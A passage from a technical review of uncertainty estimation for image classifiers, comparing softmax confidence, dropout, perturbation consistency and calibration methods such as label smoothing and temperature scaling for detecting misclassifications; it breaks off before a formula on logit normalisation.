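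In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score comes closest to a purely epistemic measure. It was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and it was the best at detecting corrupted images, although they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. But it could not separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary ImageNet images, as the two-input example predicts.

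Most of the other methods had a failure AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's, even though Mucsányi and colleagues used the best of 14 ways to turn outputs into a score for each of the 12 distributional methods. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared in a comparison limited to classifiers of similar accuracy.

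Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace part of the entanglement between expected entropy and mutual information to the arithmetic of averaging a finite number of passes. Suppose five passes each put all their probability on one of two classes, so that the expected entropy is zero. They can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives a mutual information of 0, 0.50 or 0.67. Values in between are possible only if at least one pass is uncertain, which raises the expected entropy. With $N$ passes, the two quantities constrain each other in this way whenever the expected entropy is at most $\ln 2 / N$, or 0.139 for five passes. Christensen and colleagues proved exactly which combinations of the two are impossible for two classes, and simulations support the result for more classes.

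For very confident predictions, the constraint also forces mutual information to be smaller than expected entropy. If four of five passes give (1, 0) and the fifth gives (0.9, 0.1), the expected entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033. Larger networks make more such predictions, and in Christensen and colleagues' experiments mutual information fell to about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest models.

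The arithmetic can't fully explain why the two scores are entangled. If it did, adding passes should separate them, because the forbidden region shrinks as $N$ grows. Larger ensembles raised the share of mutual information, but Christensen and colleagues saw no clear trend in how entangled the scores were.

The split is still popular. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls it standard for selective prediction, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) says mutual information has succeeded in detecting misclassified inputs. Both descriptions are compatible with the benchmark results, because a score that is highly correlated with expected entropy will find many errors. To justify the extra passes, however, it has to find more errors than the MSP does.

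### Why checking for flipped labels adds little

Other scores are computed by perturbing the image instead of the network. A prediction scores lower if, for example, a slight rotation of the image changes the label. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) shows why such checks mostly repeat information already in the network's output on the original image.

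The logit margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes in the logits after a perturbation. For the label to flip from class $\hat y$ to class $j$, the logit of $j$ must gain at least $\gamma$ on the logit of $\hat y$, so

$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat y}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 .$$

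The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the margin is 2, for example, the shortest perturbation that produces a tie lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1. Its length is $\sqrt 2$.

A flip therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The margin is available from the ordinary pass, and with two classes it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. Flips can add information only if wrong predictions tend to move further than right ones with the same logits. Kalita and Singh prove that otherwise no score built from the logits and the perturbed outputs can have a higher failure AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone. That best score need not be the MSP, so the theorem by itself does not show how good the MSP is.

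They tested the condition on 84 runs. In each run, they sorted images into ten groups of similar margin and checked whether the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, meaning that wrong predictions moved about as far as right ones. It exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs.

The main comparison covers 201 evaluations. The consistency score averages two quantities: the share of six mild perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and one minus the average change in the top probability. The perturbations include a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression.

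| Models | Runs | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, consistency | Consistency ahead of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0 of 16 configurations |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0 of 36 runs, against the ensemble's MSP |

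For the frozen convolutional networks, in which only a new last layer was trained on the target data, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where a second score would be most useful, label stability alone had an AUROC of 0.508.

Averaging the outputs for perturbed copies of an image worked better than counting how often the predicted label changed. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. On the thirteen mixed designs, it only equalled the MSP, at 0.865, while agreement between the copies' labels reached 0.742. With dropout, too, the average of several outputs is a better guide to errors than the disagreement between them. Chow's rule suggests that this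 is because averaging can bring the stated probabilities closer to the true ones, whereas disagreement is at best an indirect sign of the probability of error.

The inequality holds for any change in the logits, including one caused by switching off units, so a dropout pass can change the predicted label only under the same condition. The test of displacement at fixed margin used only image perturbations, so it doesn't show whether wrong predictions move further under dropout. Most of Kalita and Singh's images were small, and the size of the deficit may not carry over to larger ones, since Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of their thirteen tasks. The redundancy did not hold where noise or a deliberate attack had corrupted the confidence.

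### Where the ordering goes wrong

Researchers have known for decades that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto) showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella, 2007) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with two-class classifiers.

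Suppose a network's confidence is 0.15 too high when it predicts "cat" but well calibrated when it predicts "dog". Cat predictions with 0.85 confidence are then right 70% of the time and dog predictions with 0.80 confidence are right 80% of the time, yet the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks the cat predictions higher. A stricter threshold for cat predictions would correct this without any information about the posterior over the weights.

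Kalita and Singh's retinal scans show how such errors arise. One disease made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images, and the networks seldom predicted it. Correcting the networks' probabilities for the change in class frequencies raised the share of these cases they recognised from 14% to 53%. The MSP's failure AUROC was 0.778 on this dataset, its lowest on the four datasets Kalita and Singh used, and negative entropy was slightly better at 0.782.

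Overconfidence far from the training data, which Gal and Ghahramani warned about, can also spoil the ranking of predictions by confidence. Akhavan Attar and colleagues propose to remedy this with the free energy, the raw-logit score that separated their two CIFAR-100 images. But on ordinary test images, Kalita and Singh found that the same kind of score did worse than the MSP on the frozen convolutional networks, with an average failure AUROC of 0.784 against 0.876. They attribute part of the gap to how they trained the last layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

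A different use of the logits gives much stronger evidence against the MSP. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, some of which were accurate but ranked their answers very badly. They subtracted the mean from each image's logits, divided by the size of the resulting vector, and used the largest value as the confidence:

$$g(x) = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}$$

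The exponent $p$ was chosen on held-out labelled images. With EfficientNet-V2-XL, no MSP threshold reduced the error rate on accepted images to 2%, but the normalised score reached that rate at 55.3% coverage. The network's predictions were unchanged, so the gain came entirely from how the score ranked them. The assumption behind the MSP clearly fails for these networks. But normalising the logits still requires only a single pass through the same network, so a Bayesian method would have to beat the normalised score as well as the MSP.

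Even a perfect score would leave some errors undetected, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make explicit. They compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage with that of an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. They bound the gap by five terms: ambiguity in the data, a model too weak for the task, wrong ranking, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and shifted data. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs:

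$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,1 - r(X) \mid X \in A^*\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,1 - r(X) \mid X \in A\,]$$

In the test set of A and B inputs, the oracle would be 100% accurate at half coverage and the MSP is 84.5% accurate. Its ranking term is zero, so the 15.5-point gap is entirely due to ambiguity, which no score computed from the inputs could recover. Mutual information is 50% accurate and has a ranking term of 34.5 points. The five terms are upper limits and can overlap, so they don't divide the gap exactly. For mutual information, the ambiguity and ranking terms add up to 84.5 points, although the gap is only 50.

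Label ambiguity may help explain why so many methods perform similarly. Rabanser and Papernot used versions of the CIFAR datasets that people had relabelled, and found that accuracy at a given coverage fell as disagreement about the labels increased. If ambiguity causes much of the remaining gap, a better confidence score could improve results only slightly.

They also found that the ranking could be improved somewhat. On CIFAR-100, with three network designs, an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap the most, and Self-Adaptive Training reduced it slightly. They attribute both improvements to reordering the predictions. Their summary metric, E-AURC, also depends on accuracy, so some of the ensemble's gain could come from making fewer mistakes.

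Rabanser and Papernot's theory links ranking error to whether a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. By that test, the MSP's ranking was far from ideal on the CAMELYON tissue images, where ConfidNet ranked errors much better than either the MSP or the dropout average. The MSP can therefore do as well as dropout while making many ranking errors, because dropout may not correct them.

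## Why can better calibration make errors harder to find?

A method can improve calibration but make errors harder to find, because calibration depends on the average size of the confidence scores and failure detection depends on their order. Some popular training methods do this by lowering confidence more on right answers than on wrong ones. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence after training, usually changes the order much less, and can improve it when a network's confidence is too low.

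### Calibration compares averages

A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence $t$, a share $t$ is right. The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\big|$$

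Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. A bin with a fifth of the predictions, a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 adds 0.02 to the ECE.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give identical answers to show that ECE is a poor measure of ranking. They drew 10,000 values of $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and each prediction was right with probability $x$. The first model's confidence was $x$ itself. The second model's confidence was $0.9 + 0.1x$, so it never fell below 90%, although half of the answers were wrong. The ECEs were 0.02 and 0.45, but both models had a failure AUROC of 0.82 because their confidence scores put the predictions in the same order.

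Reducing ECE can also destroy a good ranking. Suppose a network makes 90 right predictions with confidence 0.99 and 10 wrong ones with confidence 0.90. Its failure AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.099, mostly from the wrong predictions. If a calibration method gives all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.90, the ECE drops to zero, but the failure AUROC drops to 0.5.

### What mixup, label smoothing and focal loss do to the ranking

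Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods known to improve calibration also help to find errors. Three of these methods change the training so that very high confidence pays less:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
- Label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the labelled class to all $K$ classes equally. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the labelled class is 0.91 instead of 1.
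- Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so examples that the network already handles well count for less.

The researchers trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and ranked predictions by MSP. "Plain" in the table means ordinary training.

| Network | CIFAR-10 failure AUROC (%), plain / mixup / label smoothing | CIFAR-100 AURC × 1,000, plain / mixup / label smoothing |
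|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.76 / 86.93 / 81.89 | 93.90 / 95.03 / 111.18 |
| WideResNet | 93.24 / 91.18 / 85.30 | 51.97 / 50.54 / 58.29 |
| DenseNet | 92.87 / 91.17 / 84.45 | 67.41 / 64.84 / 76.24 |
| ConvMixer | 92.02 / 90.25 / 86.01 | 76.96 / 70.87 / 83.50 |

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup cut ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but lowered failure AUROC by 3.8 percentage points. Label smoothing lowered failure AUROC by 8.9 points, far more than the 0.6 to 1.6 points of variation between runs. The harm was similar on ImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-18.

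Zhu and colleagues conclude that most calibration methods are "useless or harmful for failure prediction". This conclusion fits label smoothing better than it fits mixup, which lowered (improved) AURC for three of the four networks on CIFAR-100. With WideResNet, the gain came from accuracy, since failure AUROC fell from 87.75% to 87.47%. The paper's AURC and E-AURC figures imply that accuracy rose from about 79.9% to 81.4%, so someone choosing a complete system would still prefer the mixup network.

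Even on CIFAR-10, the effect of mixup depends on the threshold. When the system accepts 95% of correct predictions, it also accepts 41.2% of the errors from a ResNet-110 trained with mixup, compared with 45.0% from one trained without it. Mixup also did better at this threshold with the other three networks. The lower AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where mixup leaves more errors among the most confident predictions. Those errors matter most to a system that accepts only its most confident predictions.

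Focal loss calibrated ResNet-110 better than mixup did, with an ECE of 1.60%, yet it left failure AUROC almost unchanged at 90.70%. The damage to failure detection therefore depends on which predictions lose confidence, not just on how much calibration improves. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing made the network under-confident on its correct answers, even as overall ECE improved. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported that methods for detecting images from new classes also made correct predictions on ordinary images under-confident.

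### How label smoothing disturbs the order

A network that learned label-smoothed targets perfectly would rank its predictions as it would without smoothing, so it is not obvious why label smoothing should affect the ranking. If $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, the smoothed target is $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$, which lowers high probabilities without changing their order.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the harm to inputs that the network has not learned well. They compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to a logit $z_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability:

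$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra effect of smoothing, $\alpha(q_k - 1/K)$. Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, $q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - r(x)$ if $r(x)$ is the probability of error. The extra downward push on the top logit is therefore

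$$\alpha\left(1 - r(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

In a network with 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, two predictions can have the same MSP even though one has a 95% chance of being right and the other 40%. Smoothing lowers the top logit with a push of 0.095 on the first and 0.040 on the second, so the push is more than twice as strong on the prediction more likely to be right. When a prediction is wrong, smoothing also pushes down the true class's logit, which widens the wrong class's lead over it.

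This argument covers only single training steps, so it doesn't prove how the finished network will behave. Xia and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in test data. Among predictions with the same MSP, a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had higher top logits on its wrong answers than on its right ones. In a ResNet-50 trained without label smoothing, the top logits were about equal for right and wrong answers.

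They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had learned less well, and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions.

| Training | Photographs accepted / wrong | Sketches accepted / wrong | Error rate on all accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7,940 / 94 | 1,148 / 74 | 1.8% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7,422 / 174 | 1,666 / 296 | 5.2% |
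| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 6,808 / 225 | 2,280 / 549 | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 6,726 / 258 | 2,362 / 647 | 10.0% |

With more smoothing, the system accepted more sketches and got a larger share of them wrong, as expected from the gradient argument. The problem also appeared on ordinary photographs, where errors nearly doubled at $\alpha = 0.1$, but it was worse on sketches.

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues varied only $\alpha$ and kept the rest of the training the same, so label smoothing clearly caused the difference. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes. Smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate slightly when the system accepted everything, but it became harmful as coverage fell. When they allowed only 1% error on accepted ImageNet images, every network trained with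 label smoothing had near-zero coverage.

Many published ImageNet networks are trained with label smoothing by default, sometimes without the paper mentioning it. An engineer who downloads a network for its accuracy may therefore get a poor MSP ranking without knowing why. Normalising the logits after training largely repairs the ranking in smoothed networks, because it lowers the score of predictions whose top logit is high compared with other predictions of similar MSP.

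### Flat minima improved both

Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this happens when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A right answer survives such changes more easily if its class leads by a wide margin, so they expected a flat minimum to widen the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. They had also noticed that failure AUROC could fall late in training while accuracy was still rising.

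They tried two existing methods of finding flat minima and combined them under the name FMFP. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that the network passes through during training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights $\theta$ whose worst neighbor still has a low loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon)$$

These are the results for ResNet-110, with correctness ranking loss as the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

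| Training | CIFAR-10: failure AUROC (%) / AURC × 1,000 / ECE (%) | CIFAR-100: failure AUROC (%) / AURC × 1,000 / ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.76 / 9.94 / 4.14 | 85.00 / 93.90 / 15.71 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 92.86 / 7.54 / 1.65 | 86.32 / 81.02 / 10.96 |
| SAM | 93.73 / 5.31 / 1.86 | 86.38 / 78.35 / 10.58 |
| SWA | 93.69 / 6.38 / 1.33 | 86.86 / 71.94 / 5.38 |
| FMFP | 93.76 / 5.57 / 0.50 | 87.24 / 69.51 / 3.41 |

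FMFP raised failure AUROC by 1.3 to 3.0 points and lowered ECE in all eight combinations of the four networks and two datasets. Part of the improvement in AURC comes from better classification. Judging by the AURC and E-AURC figures, FMFP raised ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 72% to 75%.

Two different ways of finding flat minima improved the ranking, which gives the explanation some support. But both also improve training in general, and the experiments don't isolate flatness as the cause. Ranking and calibration also didn't always improve together. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised WideResNet's failure AUROC from 87.75% to 89.23%, while its ECE got slightly worse, from 7.19% to 7.61%.

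These results also matter for Bayesian methods, because SWAG uses the SWA weights as the center of its Gaussian. If SWAG beats an ordinary network, the improvement may come from the averaged weights rather than from sampling around them. A fair baseline for SWAG would be the MSP of the SWA network, which needs only one pass per image.

### When temperature scaling changes the order

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, $T$, which engineers usually choose to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers the MSP, one below 1 raises it, and the predicted class never changes. Writing $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the new MSP is

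$$p_{\max}(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_j)/T}}.$$

Temperature can change the order of the predictions only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the sum has one term, so the MSP always rises with the margin between the two logits, whatever the temperature.

Suppose a network has ten classes. Prediction A has logits of 2 and 1 for two classes and −10 for the other eight, so the top class has one close competing class. Prediction B has a logit of 3 for one class and 0 for the other nine, so the top class has many distant competing classes.

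| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | A |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | B |

The order switches at a temperature of about 0.91. As $T$ falls, the closest rival dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches a ranking by the margin between the top two logits, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. As $T$ grows, the MSP approaches

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\hat y} - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

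where $\bar z$ is the mean logit, so the ranking depends on how far the winner stands above the average. By that measure A leads with 9.7 to B's 2.7. Neither ranking is right in general, because it depends on whether close rivals or numerous distant ones are the better sign of an error in a given network.

Researchers often overlook this. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling doesn't affect failure detection, which is exactly true only for their two-class tasks. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes the same general claim, and in its experiments the AUROC of the dropout uncertainty stayed at 0.722 after scaling. By contrast, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC before and after scaling because the order may change.

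### Why two studies disagreed about temperature scaling

Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling slightly harmed failure detection when they fitted $T$ on validation data. Fitting $T$ on the test set, which no real user could do, brought a negligible improvement. Galil and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling usually raised the failure AUROC of their 523 ImageNet classifiers.

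The two groups probably got conflicting results because they tested different kinds of networks. In Galil and colleagues' results, the networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which means they had been under-confident. Networks with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues used plainly trained networks on CIFAR, where over-confidence is common, so most of their temperatures were probably above 1.

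*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) replaces the absolute gap in ECE with a signed one, so that a positive score means over-confidence and a negative score means under-confidence. All six networks tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were over-confident, but nine of the 13 tested on ImageNet were under-confident, including most of the recent transformer designs.

The number of classes may also matter. Suppose that in a network with 1,000 classes, 999 rival logits all lie 8 below the winner. Each rival gets a probability of only 0.00025, but together they take a quarter of the total. The resulting MSP of 0.75 reflects the number of classes more than any serious competitor. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the rivals' combined share to about 0.01%, so the ranking depends mainly on close rivals. This would explain larger effects on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although neither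 group tested it directly.

Later results on CIFAR agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three network designs on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five seeds. ECE improved every time, but E-AURC hardly changed. They accept that scaling can reorder predictions and describe the possible gain as small.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar limit outside image classification, in an audit that includes tests on MASSIVE, a multilingual collection of requests to voice assistants. Temperature scaling corrected the overall calibration of every version of one system, including an under-confident version that needed a temperature below 1. Across the audited systems, the AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones still ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. One system was well calibrated without any adjustment, with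 an ECE of 0.020, yet its AUROC was 0.905.

In some reports of unchanged AUROC, the AUROC measures something other than failure detection. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, found that calibration after training cut ECE by 54% to 77% and left AUROC almost the same. That AUROC appears to measure how well the models separate diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether errors became easier to find.

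Temperature scaling is meant to improve calibration, but it can make it worse. Galil and colleagues found that it sometimes raised ECE, because the fitting procedure minimises negative log-likelihood rather than ECE. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, it raised the ECE of Monte Carlo dropout from 0.035 to 0.043.

An engineer can avoid most of these problems by using separate temperatures for ranking and calibration. The first, chosen by failure AUROC on labelled validation images, is used to rank the predictions, and the second to produce the probability that users see. If tuning the first doesn't improve the ranking, the engineer can leave it at 1.

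Calibration still matters when someone sets the threshold as a probability. Ao and colleagues point out that a rule sending every prediction below 95% confidence to a doctor will refer too many correct ones if the network is under-confident. Choosing the threshold on validation data also solves that problem, but it requires labelled cases from the hospital that will use the system.

### Which kinds of calibration could improve the ranking?

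Across Galil and colleagues' classifiers, better calibration was loosely associated with better ranking. The rank correlation between ECE and failure AUROC was −0.44, where a negative value means that the two improve together. Within families of similar networks, the correlation could be negative or positive. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, whose ranking tended to get worse as their calibration improved. ECE is therefore a poor guide for choosing a failure detector.

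Methods that recalibrate only the MSP can't correct the order in which it ranks predictions. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, so it may tie two predictions but never swaps them. Histogram binning gives every prediction in a confidence interval the same value, which loses their order. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason. They also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the logits class by class, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which all three methods lowered failure AUROC.

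Ao and colleagues are more optimistic about class-specific corrections. They raise the temperature for classes on which the network is over-confident and lower it for the others. For an EfficientNet on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling left ECE at 14.4%, while their version reduced it to 1.4%. They also report better risk-coverage curves. In principle, this can correct a network that is too confident about one class. But dividing the logits by different numbers can also change the predicted class, so a better curve doesn't by itself prove that the ranking improved.

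A more flexible calibrator chooses a temperature for each image. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) uses a misclassified photograph of a cat to show why this is needed. The network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.455 and the true class 0.412. A calibrator trained with the usual cross-entropy loss raised the wrong class to 0.538. Cross-entropy loss falls whenever the true class's probability rises, and sharpening the output can raise the probabilities of both top classes at the expense of the others.

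The paper's alternative loss rewards high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Its calibrator sets the temperature using the network's probabilities for altered copies of the image, such as a rotated or grey version. On the cat photograph, it lowered the confidence in the wrong class to 0.292. One chosen image proves little, but the method can give different confidences to two predictions with identical logits, which a single temperature can't.

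Multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration, would guarantee a good ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as overall. Gollakota and colleagues (2025) tie it to the test that Rabanser and Papernot use for ranking error, which is whether a second model can predict the network's mistakes better than the network's own confidence does. Checking for multicalibration therefore means training an error predictor, which again requires enough labelled mistakes to learn from.

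## Do architecture and training matter more than the uncertainty method?

When detecting errors with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the choice of pretrained network can matter far more than adding Monte Carlo dropout. The evidence suggests that the difference between networks comes more from training than from architecture, and a small change to the confidence score removes much of it.

### One score on 523 networks

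Galil and colleagues took their 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries, Torchvision and timm, and ranked each network's predictions by MSP. Failure AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. The ranking did not generally separate errors from correct predictions better in more accurate networks, as the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03.

Within families of similar networks, accuracy often correlated strongly with how well a network ranked its errors, but the direction varied. The correlation was +0.84 among 31 vision transformers, meaning the more accurate ones tended to rank their errors better, but −0.68 among 28 XCiT transformers. Choosing the largest network in a family may therefore give a better or a worse failure detector, depending on the family.

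The differences between networks matter most when the required accuracy is high. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the top 80%. No other kind of network reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, classifies about 86% of all images correctly, but it did not reach 95% or 99% accuracy on its most confident predictions, however few of them were accepted.

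Galil and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes on 11 of the networks, all VGG or MobileNet designs. It lowered failure AUROC on every one, by 0.74 to 2.25 percentage points and 1.7 on average. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most 0.22 points.

Galil and colleagues' test doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because they ranked the dropout predictions by entropy and the baseline by MSP. For a VGG-16 network without dropout sampling, Cattelan and Silva measured a failure AUROC of 86.6% with MSP and 85.6% with entropy. What appears to be the same network lost 1.7 points in the dropout test, so the switch to entropy could account for more than half of the loss. By contrast, Jaeger and colleagues ranked by the top probability of the averaged dropout predictions in their benchmark and found small gains on ordinary test data.

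Whether dropout slightly helps or slightly hurts, its effect is small compared with the 11-point range across networks. That comparison overstates how much the choice of network matters, though, because the range depends only on the best and worst of 523 classifiers. Half of the networks are within about three points of the best one. The 11 networks in the dropout test also all had an above-median AUROC before dropout, so the test doesn't show what dropout would do for the worst ones.

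### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

To isolate the effect of training, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed in only one training method. Knowledge distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a "teacher" network, as well as or instead of the plain labels. It raised failure AUROC in almost every pair, and its median gain was larger than those of adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset and semi-supervised learning.

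The student doesn't seem to inherit its ability to rank its own errors from the teacher, because distillation helped even when the teacher was much worse at this. Developers made one set of networks by removing parts of a trained network and using the original as the teacher for the smaller version. The smaller networks outperformed their teachers, whereas networks pruned without distillation showed no improvement. Galil and colleagues could not explain why distillation helps.

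Distillation can reverse the effect of size. Among ordinary XCiT transformers, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and failure AUROC was −0.79, so larger models tended to be worse at separating their errors from their correct predictions. Among distilled XCiTs, the correlation was +0.35.

An earlier version of the survey, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), covered 484 networks and called the vision transformer "by far the most superior architecture". The later, larger survey found this advantage in only some vision transformers. Others with the same basic design lacked it when trained with different recipes.

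The paper lists the settings of seven recipes. These are the ones most relevant to the explanation. SAM is sharpness-aware minimization, the flat-minimum method. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area.

| Recipe | Pretraining on a larger dataset | Batch size | Dropout in training | CutMix | Among the best at ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
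| Original vision transformer | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revised version of the original | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAM | No | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeiT | No | 1,024 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III | No | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III with pretraining | Yes | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
| Torchvision | No | 512 | No | Yes | No |

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since the SAM recipe didn't use it and one of the weaker recipes did. In eight matched pairs of DeiT III networks, pretraining raised failure AUROC by only 0.16 points. More data isn't enough either. Plex L, a transformer pretrained on four billion images and designed to give reliable uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen of the transformers in the survey scored higher after pretraining on a far smaller dataset, and one of them has only 22 million parameters.

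Galil and colleagues also ruled out the optimizer and advanced image augmentation, which left batch size as the only possible cause they had identified. They doubted that a twofold difference in batch size could have such a large effect and concluded that the cause was unknown.

However, in the table, CutMix and dropout in training separate the good recipes from the others as perfectly as batch size does. The paper dismisses augmentation because the best recipes did well without the advanced kinds. This shows that augmentation didn't give those recipes their advantage, but CutMix may still have damaged the ranking in the other four. CutMix resembles mixup, which lowered failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Label smoothing can't explain the split by itself, because the paper lists it for all three of the best recipes. The seven recipes differ in too many settings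 to tell which one is responsible.

The small network MobileNetV2 allows a more direct comparison between the effects of training and dropout. Galil and colleagues tested a version with an accuracy of 71.9% and a failure AUROC of 86.1%. Cattelan and Silva tested a network of the same design with an accuracy of 72.2% and a failure AUROC of 81.7%. The AUROCs are too far apart for the two versions to have the same weights, and the second was probably trained with a newer recipe from the same library. If so, retraining lowered failure AUROC by 4.4 points with almost no effect on accuracy. Dropout changed the first version's AUROC by 1.4 points, even though entropy scoring put dropout at a disadvantage.

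### Normalising the logits after training

Cattelan and Silva asked whether a poor ranking comes from the network itself or only from the way softmax turns its logits into a confidence score. They tested more than 20 scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers without retraining any of them. The best one overall was centred p-norm normalisation, which divides the largest centred logit by the size of the whole vector. With $a_k = z_k - \bar z$ for the centred logits and $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the score equals

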